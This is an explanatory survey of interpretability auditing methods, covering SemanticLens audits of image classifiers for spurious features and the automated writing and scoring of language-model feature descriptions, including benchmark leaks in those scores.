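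To test the labels, Dreyer and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 40 pictures of each concept, and measured how strongly each neuron responded to pictures of its assigned label. A score of 1 means no other concept on the list activated the neuron more, and 0 means none activated it less. They compared SemanticLens with CLIP-Dissect and with INVERT, which needs annotated images. The table gives the average scores for 200 neurons from each of two networks. The label lists are ImageNet's class names, Broden's concepts and Paco, which includes many object parts.

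| Network and label list | Random label | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| ResNet50, Broden | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| ResNet50, Paco | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| VGG-16, Broden | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| VGG-16, Paco | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

SemanticLens did best on Paco, perhaps because cropping helps with small parts of objects, but it wasn't more accurate overall. Even the best method in each row scored only 0.49 to 0.80, so many labels did not name the concept that activated the neuron most.

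SemanticLens shares a weakness with every method that uses only activating examples. Thirty images are the top 0.06% of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, and a label that fits them may not fit the other images the unit responds to. For some of their most interpretable neurons, Oikarinen and Weng found that labels usually fitted images sampled from the top 0.1% well, but that images from the top 1% and 5% often showed things only loosely related to the label.

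### Scoring a unit against both lists

For an audit, someone writes a list of valid phrases and a list of spurious ones. Each unit then gets two alignment scores, one for the best match on each list. With *s* for cosine similarity and ϑ<sub>∅</sub> for the empty template, they are

$$a_k^{\text{valid}} = \max_{v \in V_{\text{valid}}} s(v, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_{\varnothing}, \vartheta_k), \qquad a_k^{\text{spur}} = \max_{v \in V_{\text{spur}}} s(v, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_{\varnothing}, \vartheta_k)$$

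Suppose a unit's best valid phrase is "curved horns", with a similarity of 0.31, and its best spurious phrase is "cart", with 0.22. The empty template has a similarity of 0.24. The valid score is 0.31 − 0.24 = +0.07 and the spurious score is 0.22 − 0.24 = −0.02, so the unit counts as valid. The negative score means that "cart" fits the unit less well than no phrase at all, though without the baseline its similarity of 0.22 might look like a partial match.

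A unit can also score above zero on both lists, as a neuron for oxen pulling carts might, and a person would then have to decide how to classify it. Because each score uses only the best match, adding phrases to a list can raise a unit's score but never lower it. Two teams could therefore audit the same model and report different numbers of spurious units because one wrote a longer list.

If both scores are negative, the unit represents something that nobody listed, or nothing that a phrase can describe. Someone then has to look at its crops and, if they show a recognisable concept, add that concept to one of the lists. The spurious list for "ox", for example, included palm trees, Indian people and watermarks found this way.

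SemanticLens does the embedding and matching automatically, but people still write the lists, decide what is valid and examine the unmatched units. Fraunhofer HHI's project page, *SemanticLens*, mentions "minimal human input", which is more accurate than the institute's announcement, where the tool is described as working without human intervention.

### Weighting units by how much the model uses them

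A palm tree neuron may be useful to a model, for example for recognising beaches. It is a problem for the class "ox" only if it affects the "ox" score. Dreyer and colleagues estimate this effect by using CRP again, this time starting from the class score and passing it back through the network. Each neuron gets a share of the score in proportion to its contribution.

In the last layer, a neuron's contribution to a class's score is roughly its activation times its weight for that class. Suppose a horn neuron has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5, a cart neuron has 1 and 1, and a sky neuron has 4 and 0. They contribute 3, 1 and 0, so their relevance is 75%, 25% and 0%. The sky neuron is the most active of the three, but someone auditing this class can ignore it.

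For "ox", Dreyer and colleagues kept only the neurons whose relevance reached at least 2.8% on some test image. They plotted each neuron by its valid and spurious scores, with a larger dot for a higher maximum relevance. Because they used the maximum, the audit includes shortcuts that matter in only a few images. But a large dot may reflect a single unusual image, and the neurons' percentages don't add up to 100.

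### The "ox" audit and 26 other classes

Besides the horn and fur neurons, the remaining "ox" neurons included ones for Indian people, palm trees and carts. To test whether these spurious features could affect the model's answer, Dreyer and colleagues generated scenes that contained them but no ox. They then compared the model's "ox" scores for these scenes with those for real photographs of oxen.

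With only one of the three features in the scene, the AUC was above 0.98, so a real ox almost always got the higher score. With all three, an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and the model ranked "ox" in its top five of 1,000 classes for more than half of the scenes. If the researchers had tested each feature separately, they might have concluded that none of them mattered much.

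They ran the same audit on an older network, VGG-16. VGG-16 also relied on carts and savanna, but had no relevant neurons for palm trees, watermarks or Indian people. In the generated scenes, the AUC with a savanna background was below 0.9 for both networks, but palm trees hurt ResNet50's performance much more than VGG-16's. This difference is better evidence for the method than either network's AUC alone, because the audit had indicated which network palm trees would affect more.

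Dreyer and colleagues then wrote about 15 valid phrases for each of 26 other ImageNet classes. In every class, some relevant neurons represented spurious or background features, such as snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and a Black person for "steel drum".

Some of the phrases on these lists are questionable. The valid phrases for "red fox" include "running through snow" and "camouflaged in grass", so a neuron that detects snow could count as valid for a fox, although it is spurious for a shovel. The list for "beer glass" includes "cold glass touch", which no photograph can show. The overall finding probably doesn't depend on these phrases, since snow and children have little to do with what a shovel or a screwdriver looks like. But the questionable phrases would affect more precise figures, such as the percentage of valid neurons in each class.

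### Pruning and retraining a melanoma model

The melanoma audit used a VGG-16 trained on part of ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images. Dreyer and colleagues used phrases based on the ABCDE rule, phrases for other skin conditions, and a list of artifacts. They embedded the crops with WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. The test set had only 2,533 images, so they used 20 activating examples per neuron instead of 30.

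The audit found neurons for valid signs such as irregular streaks and a blue-white veil. It also found neurons for measurement scales, blue band-aids and red skin. Red skin and band-aids counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while rulers counted slightly more towards melanoma.

Dreyer and colleagues tried two ways to correct the model. The first was to prune 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output. The second was to retrain the model after changing its training data. They used the artifact neurons' activating examples to find and remove training images with artifacts, then pasted artifacts onto random training images so that the artifacts would no longer predict the diagnosis. Both corrections improved accuracy on test images without artifacts. Accuracy on melanomas rose only slightly, from 71.4% to 72.8%, and only a minority of the test images were melanomas.

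Pruning and retraining differed much more when Dreyer and colleagues added artifacts to clean test images. They pasted in rulers and band-aids cut from other pictures, or blended the whole image with 30% of a reddish colour. Retraining greatly reduced the effect of all three artifacts, while pruning made the model only slightly less sensitive to them. The red tint still lowered the pruned model's accuracy on non-melanomas by more than 20%.

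Other neurons probably carried some information about the artifacts, but too little for an artifact phrase to be their best match. The fall on non-melanomas is also odd, because the audit had found that red skin counted towards "not melanoma", so a red tint should have helped the model with these images. The tint may have hurt because it changed the colour of the lesion as well as the skin. An audit can identify the right artifact without predicting how it will affect the model, so the corrected model still needs testing on altered images.

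### How well the embeddings agree with people

All of these results assume that CLIP and similar models judge pictures to be alike when people do. Dreyer and colleagues tested this in user studies with over 218 online participants, using neurons from several ImageNet classifiers. The studies covered three measures:

- **Similarity** is the cosine similarity between the average embeddings of two neurons.
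- **Clarity** is the average similarity between all pairs of a neuron's activating examples. It is high if the examples have an obvious common theme.
- **Polysemanticity** is high if the examples form two groups that differ from each other. An algorithm splits them into two clusters, and the score is 1 minus the similarity of the clusters.

The measures agreed well with people's ratings (correlations above 0.74). In one task, participants saw three sets of crops, two from the same neuron and one from another, and picked the odd one out. They were right 85.6% of the time, while using the embeddings gave the right answer over 97% of the time. Participants were paid per task, which gave them a reason to hurry, so more careful people might do better.

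The researchers kept 218 of 306 submitted results and discarded the rest, mostly for low accuracy on tasks that had a known answer. Discarding them is a sensible way to remove random clicking, but it also makes the agreement look somewhat better. The studies support using embeddings to group ordinary photographs. They didn't test whether an audit assigns the right phrases, or whether it helps people find more shortcuts than they would without it.

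### Polysemantic units and transformers

Averaging a unit's crops works well when they all show the same thing. If half show carts and half show horns, the average lies between the two. Suppose "cart" would score +0.07 on the cart crops alone and −0.04 on the horn crops alone. Its score for the whole unit would be only about +0.02. Dreyer and colleagues discarded labels that scored below 0.025 in one of their analyses. With that cutoff, the unit would match neither list, and the audit would miss a shortcut unless someone looked at the crops.

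VGG-16 had many neurons that were hard to read, which is one reason its alignment scores were lower than those of larger, more accurate networks. A low score can therefore mean either that a model uses bad features or that its units are hard to read, so ranking models by alignment alone would be unfair.

Vision transformers, the design behind many newer image models, are even harder to audit. Their neurons tended to have less clear themes, and their activations can be negative as well as positive. To handle the negative values, Dreyer and colleagues treated each neuron as two units, one for its highest activations and one for its lowest. They had no version of CRP for transformers, so they cropped the images using a coarser map of where the neuron was active.

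SAEs are a natural solution. In a follow-up by much of the same team, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained SAEs with 30,000 features on the last layer of CLIP's own image encoder, which is a transformer. To estimate how much feature *j* matters to the match *y* between an image and a phrase, they multiplied its activation by the gradient:

$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

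A feature's relevance approximates how much *y* would fall if the feature were switched off. The researchers looked for features with high relevance but low alignment with every expected phrase. They also flagged features whose relevance was more than three standard deviations above its usual level. For example, if a feature's relevance to "crane" averages 2% on photographs of cranes, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, a relevance of 4% on another image is four standard deviations above average and would be flagged.

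The SAE features covered far more concepts than ordinary directions in the same layer. They had 5,363 distinct labels, while principal components had fewer than 500. But most SAE features had low clarity. Those with stronger activations were usually clearer, which is useful because they also tend to affect the output more.

### When the embedding model has faults of its own

The follow-up study also shows that CLIP is not fully reliable as the judge in an audit. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues inspected the flagged features by hand and found over 220 failure cases. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", and others from compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat". CLIP also confused objects with written words in the picture, and sometimes relied on spurious visual cues.

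The same mistakes could put a unit on the wrong list in a SemanticLens audit. For example, a neuron that responds to printed text might match the concept the text names. Longer descriptions and templates reduced some of these errors, and larger versions of CLIP made fewer of them.

Oikarinen and Weng found a related problem with simple visual patterns. CLIP-Dissect gave the label "underwater" to a neuron that was probably detecting blue, and "zebra" to one that was probably detecting stripes. It missed that another neuron responded to white backgrounds. Many shortcuts are background features of this kind, so these errors matter more in an audit than in a general description of a network.

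A classifier built on WhyLesionCLIP, the judge in the melanoma audit, learned one of the shortcuts that the audit was supposed to detect. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues trained a simple melanoma classifier on WhyLesionCLIP's image embeddings and found that two of the most influential features were red and pink tints. When they made the test images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Adding random variation along the red direction during training reduced the drop in melanoma accuracy from about 21 percentage points to about 5.

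WhyLesionCLIP can still recognise red skin, because it had to represent redness to match a neuron with the phrase "red skin" in the audit. The classifier learned the link between redness and harmless lesions from the ISIC images. In the tests on ordinary photographs, matching images with text was less prone to spurious correlations than training a classifier on the embeddings. The risk is greater for a cue that the embedding model doesn't represent or can't separate from a valid sign. A neuron for that cue would match the wrong phrase or none, and the scores wouldn't reveal the error.

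The choice of embedding model affects the results. In the tests with generated pictures, SemanticLens's average label score ranged from 0.49 to 0.54 across three versions of CLIP. Repeating an audit with a second embedding model would show which matches depend on the first, though two models trained on similar data may share the same weaknesses. For specialised images, there may be no suitable embedding model. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that researchers could then use the audited model's own embeddings, but these may group images less sensibly, and any errors in how the model represents concepts would carry over to its audit.

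### Extending the audit to language models

SemanticLens needs only examples that activate a unit and a model that can embed them, so in principle it could also work on text, audio or video. But all the published experiments use images, and PyPI's *SemanticLens* page describes the public software as a library for large vision models. *Explainable and Robust Machine Learning* (Samek, 2025), a keynote by one of the method's developers, lists language models as a next step.

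*ICA Lens* (2026) used independent component analysis, a statistical method for separating mixed signals, to find directions, called components, in the activations of three language models. Experts examined 50 random components from each model and found a usable label for 142 of the 150. They wrote the labels by hand and didn't compare them with lists of valid and spurious concepts, so the study shows that most components can be named, but not whether the models should use them.

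## Writing and scoring feature descriptions automatically

A language model may have millions of SAE features, and nobody can list in advance everything they might respond to. Researchers instead use an explainer to write a description of each feature from examples that activate it, and a scorer to predict the feature's activity from that description alone. A description scores higher when the predictions are closer to the feature's real activity.

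### Simulating a neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this procedure at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. They ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 and showed GPT-4 the ones that activated each neuron most (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). GPT-4 then simulated each neuron by using the description to predict an activation for every token in a set of texts.

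The simulation score is the correlation between the real and the predicted activations. According to *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), OpenAI's code computes it over the tokens of all the texts together.

The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its activation is 8 on "stop" in "Please don't stop now" and zero on every word of "The bus stop closed". If the description is "the word 'stop'", the scorer will predict 8 in both places. The description then scores a perfect 1 on the first text alone, but only 0.65 on both texts together. A description that is too broad can therefore get a very high score if the scorer sees only activating examples.

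Most of the GPT-2 descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a score of at least 0.8, and that people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. The neurons themselves were probably a large part of the reason for the low scores. In one layer, the neurons' average score was 0.147. When the researchers searched the same layer for directions that were easy to describe, those directions averaged 0.718, although the search optimised the score itself.

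### Detection and fuzzing

An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so predicting when it is active matters more than predicting how strongly. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) therefore asked the scorer yes-or-no questions. They collected activations on 10 million tokens and showed the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B) 40 short excerpts for each feature, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed.

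In *detection*, the scorer reads the description and an unmarked excerpt and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the excerpt. In *fuzzing*, each excerpt has either its active tokens or randomly chosen inactive tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether every marked token fits the description.

For both tests, the score can be the balanced accuracy. TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones:

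$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Paulo and colleagues' prompt includes a practice item with the description "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The table shows which words are marked in the item's five excerpts, the correct answers, and the answers an imaginary scorer might give.

| Marked words | Correct answer | Scorer's answer |
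|---|---|---|
| "tight end" | yes | yes |
| "about", "men" | no | no |
| "defensive", "to the" | no | yes |
| "running backs", "end" | yes | yes |
| "line", "tackle" (twice), "guard" | yes | no |

The scorer is right about two of the three correctly marked excerpts and one of the two wrongly marked ones. Its plain accuracy is 60%, and its balanced accuracy is ½(2/3 + 1/2) ≈ 0.58. Answering "yes" every time would also give a plain accuracy of 60%, but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. Some newer pipelines, such as the one in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), report an AUC for both tests instead.

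Comparing scores from different tests can show what a description lacks. One feature was described, roughly, as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The description scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer could match a marked "is" to it, but only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs occur in almost any text. Another feature, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, which requires the scorer to predict exactly which part of the address activates the feature.

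Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the activating text. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). The table gives their estimates of what it cost in 2024 to score 100,000 features on 100 texts each.

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
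| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Writing descriptions for a million features costs about $200. EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could process 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

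### Choosing the examples

The explainer's description of a feature depends on which activating examples it is given. One feature in Paulo and colleagues' study responded most strongly to buffers, in the sense of something that separates or protects. Given just the top examples, the explainer described only that concept, and the description scored 0.74 on detection. When the examples came from the whole range of activations, the explainer added "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the score rose to 0.93, which suggests that the feature responds partly to spelling.

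Sampling widely can also produce a worse description. Another feature's top examples were clearly about food, often leftovers, and a description based on them scored 0.89. The explainer used a wider sample to produce a vague description about prepositions, articles and possession, which scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

Wide sampling gave higher average scores in a test on more than 500 features. The median detection score was about 0.74, compared with 0.51 for descriptions assigned to the wrong features. Descriptions from Llama and Claude scored about as well as a person's.

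### Describing what a feature does to the output

Some features are hard to describe from the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it follow no simple pattern. Input-based descriptions may also reveal little about a unit's effects. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons and found little sign that the neurons had the causal role described.

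Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the explainer a list of tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. They get the list in one of two ways. VocabProj takes the feature's direction *v* and applies the model's own final step, which turns activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v)$$

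The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores in *w* and the 50 with the lowest. Finding these tokens takes only one matrix multiplication and no activating examples. TokenChange amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 random prompts, and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the descriptions in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, they steered the model with the feature and with two random ones, and a judge model had to pick the text that matched the description, which it would get right a third of the time by guessing.

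Descriptions based on activating examples did better on the input test, and those based on output tokens did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Descriptions based on both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests. For example, one feature was active in text about business and competition, while its output tokens were about war. Together these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

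The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. A team that looks for an expected feature only in input descriptions could therefore miss it even when those descriptions are accurate.

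Output tokens can also help in building prompts that activate "dead" features, which no text in the dataset activates. Using prompts built from the output tokens and descriptions, Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated 62% of the dead features they tried in Gemma-2's main activation stream, but only 9.1% of those in its MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and one token, so activating a feature this way doesn't show that it would ever activate in normal use.

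### Several descriptions for one unit

A single description can't fit a polysemantic unit well. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning and has the explainer describe each cluster. If the five descriptions are alike, the unit probably has one meaning. OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

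To score a description, the researchers generated text about the concept and measured how well the unit's activations separated that text from ordinary text. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of PRISM's five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85, while OpenAI's single descriptions had 0.64. This comparison favors PRISM, because the best of five descriptions will score fairly well even by chance; when the descriptions were taken from other neurons, the best of five still reached 0.65. The improvement from 0.65 to 0.85 is evidence that PRISM's descriptions fit, but the average over all five of them was also only 0.65.

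PRISM helped much less with SAE features. On features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, PRISM's best descriptions had an AUC of 0.54, compared with 0.58 for Gur-Arieh and colleagues' combined descriptions.

### Finding out what is wrong with a description

A low score doesn't show whether the description is too broad, too narrow or about something else. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four metrics to separate these problems. The judge model rates how strongly each text expresses the described concept, as 0 (not at all), 1 (partly) or 2 (clearly). *FADE* leaves out texts rated 1.

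| Metric | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether new text written from the description activates the feature more than random text does | \|2 × AUC − 1\| |
| Responsiveness | Whether natural texts with the concept activate the feature more than those without it | \|2 × AUC − 1\| |
| Purity | Whether strong activations are limited to the concept | average precision |
| Faithfulness | Whether steering with the feature makes the model write about the concept | (*R*<sub>max</sub> − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *R*<sub>0</sub>) |

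Average precision is the precision averaged over all activation thresholds, with each threshold weighted by the recall it adds. *R*<sub>0</sub> is the share of outputs that express the concept with the feature switched off, and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the highest share that any steering strength produces. If steering raises the share from 10% to 28%, faithfulness is 0.18/0.9 = 0.2, and if steering never raises the share, faithfulness is zero.

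One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the texts that activated it contained the word. Clarity was low because a language model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing. Another feature responded to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowered clarity and purity.

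Puri and colleagues used these metrics to improve the prompts for their explainer. On Gemma Scope features, clarity rose from 0.43 for the existing public descriptions to 0.57, and purity from 0.60 to 0.69. Larger SAEs were harder to describe, and clarity fell to 0.46 when the number of features rose from about 16,000 to 65,000. Faithfulness was low throughout, at about 0.17 for SAE features and 0.01 for neurons, perhaps partly because the metric gives no credit to a feature that suppresses its concept.

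### Explainers that run experiments

Bills and colleagues had already raised some scores by having GPT-4 generate counterexamples and revise its description based on how the neuron responded to them. MAIA, a 2024 agent for studying image models, extends this into a series of experiments. According to Atkinson and Feucht, it gives the vision-language model GPT-4V tools to find images that activate a unit, generate new ones, edit them and record the results. For example, the agent could find that a neuron responds to dogs on grass, then remove the grass from the pictures and see whether the activation drops.

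MAIA's developers tested it on artificial neurons with known meanings. Human judges clearly preferred its descriptions to those of an earlier one-step method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions by people who had the same tools. The developers also used MAIA on a classifier trained to recognise dog breeds from pictures with misleading backgrounds. MAIA picked out neurons that indicated a breed regardless of the background, and a simple classifier that used only those neurons did better on the test set than one that used all the neurons.

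### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a language model to describe activations directly. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector *h* in place of a word and writes a few paragraphs of text. The reconstructor reads only that text and tries to recover the vector. Training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction, which they measure as the fraction of variance explained:

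$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) would be 0 for a reconstructor that always returned the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. The verbalizer first learns to imitate Claude's summaries of the text that led up to each activation. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to 0.6 to 0.8. Without the summaries, the verbalizer writes nonsense. The summaries also discourage a code that the reconstructor could use but people couldn't read, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes.

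The text that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes about a model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't give when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B was better at guessing a writer's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written, from NLA text about its own activations than from the original writing. This was true for almost all of 32 ways of asking. An NLA also remains usable after the model is lightly fine-tuned, with little loss of explained variance, according to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). But NLA text often includes invented details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely more on themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

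An NLA describes the activations at one position in a text, but a feature check usually needs a description of a feature across many texts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) tried giving the verbalizer an SAE feature's direction instead of an activation. This sometimes produced a reasonable description without any activating examples, and it costs less than using a frontier model as the explainer.

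Lin and Chanin also tried three ways of using an NLA to score an existing description. Passing the description to the reconstructor and comparing the result with the feature's direction worked poorly. Comparing the description with the verbalizer's text worked better, and using only the last paragraph of that text, which happened to be about the token itself, worked slightly better still. They call these experiments unscientific and don't know why the method sometimes works.

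### Matching descriptions to expected features

Once every feature has a description, the remaining step is to find the descriptions that match the expected features. One way is to embed each description and each expected feature and compute their cosine similarity, as Lin and Chanin do when they compare two descriptions. They give no cutoff for a match, and a cutoff that suits one embedding model may not suit another.

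A team can choose its own cutoff by computing the similarity between the expected concept and a sample of descriptions known to be unrelated. Suppose an SAE has 20,000 features, 100 of which concern legal citations, and the team sets the cutoff so that 1% of unrelated descriptions pass. Then 199 of the 19,900 unrelated descriptions would still pass. A stricter cutoff would remove more of them but also lose some real matches, especially those worded differently from the expected concept.

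Embeddings are also better at recognising topics than grammar. Paulo and colleagues tested a low-compute score based on the embedding similarity between a description and the activating text. The description of a feature for conjunctions such as "plus" scored only 0.43, because a sentence about installation costs is not similar to a statement about conjunctions. The same description scored 0.73 under simulation. Across features, the embedding score's correlation with people's ratings was only 0.32.

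The other way is to ask a language model whether the description and the expected concept mean the same thing. Puri and colleagues measured how often cheaper judges agreed with GPT-4o on the similar task of rating whether a text expresses a described concept. GPT-4o mini agreed on 93.4% of the texts that GPT-4o had rated 0 and 79.3% of those it had rated 2, but 44.8% of the partial matches. GPT-4o can also be wrong, so a disagreement isn't always the cheaper judge's mistake.

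Even 93.4% agreement may not be enough when matches are rare. If a judge compared all 20,000 descriptions with "legal citation" and every disagreement of this kind became a false match, it would accept about 79 of the 100 real matches and 1,313 wrong ones. If it compared only the descriptions that passed the embedding cutoff, it would accept about 13 wrong ones. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because descriptions that pass the cutoff are the most easily mistaken for matches. Using both methods still leaves a much shorter list for a person to read.

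Descriptions that are accurate but too broad are a harder problem. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe a model trained only on Python code. General-purpose explainers gave its units descriptions such as "snippets of code". An explainer that the team wrote specifically for Python produced descriptions such as "for loop and its iterable".

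Suppose we expect the model to have a unit for "for" loops. The description "snippets of code" fits everything that activates such a unit, but it fits a unit for function names or brackets equally well. A lenient judge would accept it as a match and a strict one would reject it, but either way we still wouldn't know whether the model has the expected unit. The broad description can get a perfect detection score if the texts that don't activate the unit are news articles. If they are other pieces of Python, the scorer will answer "yes" to all of them and the balanced accuracy will be 0.5.

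*Semantic Regexes* (2025) proposes writing descriptions in a structured language instead of free text, which should make their scope clearer. A more direct way to check for a particular expected feature is to give the scorer "for loop" as the description, for example, and test it on Python code with and without such loops, including "while" loops as near misses. A high score would be evidence that the unit matches the expected feature, even if the explainer had only written "snippets of code".

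## When descriptions and their scores mislead

A high score supports a description only if the scorer needed the description to get it. Chen tested whether scorers need descriptions by looking for simple rules that do well on the same tests without them. Most of the test data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with their descriptions and scores.

### Test items that give away the answer

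In fuzzing, the scorer has to tell correctly marked excerpts from wrongly marked ones. A typical run on Neuronpedia has 20 excerpts that activate the feature and five that don't, and a program marks tokens in each. In the activating excerpts, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that excerpt. In the others, it marks random tokens. The number it marks in each is the average number of active tokens per activating excerpt, including those below the 30% cutoff, rounded up.

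Suppose every activating excerpt has four active tokens, with activations of 10, 4, 2 and 1. The program marks only the first two, because the others are below 3. It then marks four tokens in every excerpt that doesn't activate the feature. A scorer could answer every question correctly by counting the marks and answering "yes" when there are two and "no" when there are four.

For 500 random features of an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, the activating excerpts averaged 1.9 marks and the others averaged 3.6. Chen tested a rule that answers "no" when an excerpt has exactly the fixed number of marks and "yes" otherwise. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. The rule has an unfair advantage because a real scorer wouldn't know the fixed number. When Chen replaced that number with the largest number of marks in the run, the rule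 scored 0.905. On another 500 features, this version scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. There were only 27 runs for Gemma features, too few to tell whether this version also beats the language models there.

There is a simple formula for the best balanced accuracy that any rule can get from the number of marks alone:

$$\text{best} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + TV), \qquad TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_+(k) - p_-(k)|$$

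Here *p*<sub>+</sub>(*k*) is the share of activating excerpts with *k* marks, and *p*<sub>−</sub>(*k*) is the same share for the other excerpts. If 40% of the activating excerpts have one mark, 30% have two, 20% have three and 10% have four, and all the other excerpts have four, then *TV* is 0.9 and the best rule scores 0.95. If both kinds of excerpt have the same distribution of marks, counting marks scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

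Other test sets have different leaks. The current version of EleutherAI's scoring software marks the same position in every non-activating excerpt, and a rule that checks only that position scores 0.978. Neuronpedia's excerpts for GPT-2 are 17 tokens long, and the strongest activation is almost always on the ninth. In a simulation test, predicting activity only on the ninth token gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations.

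The language models don't seem to have relied on counting. Chen redrew the marks so that both kinds of excerpt had the same distribution, which reduced the counting rule's accuracy to 0.499. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001. Its original score was therefore probably valid, but the original test alone couldn't have shown that. The risk is greater when researchers train a scorer on such data. A small model that Chen trained on the centred excerpts without any descriptions scored 83% as high as the same model trained with descriptions.

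Chen also built a cleaner simulation test for 49 of the GPT-2 features, using 64-token passages of web text cut at random positions. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Its predictions had a mean correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the right description, and 0.013 when it was given another feature's description. With Llama 3.1 8B as the scorer, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. The descriptions therefore contain useful information about the features.

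Chen points out that none of this shows that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. Jev's scores ranked the features similarly on the centred excerpts and on the cleaner passages, with a rank correlation of 0.732, and a preregistered test did not find that the leak had changed the order. But the test may have been too weak to detect a change. When Chen deliberately added a position cue for half of the features, the test missed it in all 200 trials.

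### High scores for random networks

Even if a description predicts a feature's activity perfectly, the feature may not reflect anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. The fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the random versions scored somewhat lower for the smallest.

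A control experiment suggests why the random networks did so well. A language model normally represents a given token by the same input vector every time. When the researchers instead used a new random vector at each occurrence, the scores fell almost to chance. With fixed vectors, even a random network processes the word "papers" consistently, so an SAE can find a feature for it that is easy for the explainer to describe and for the scorer to predict.

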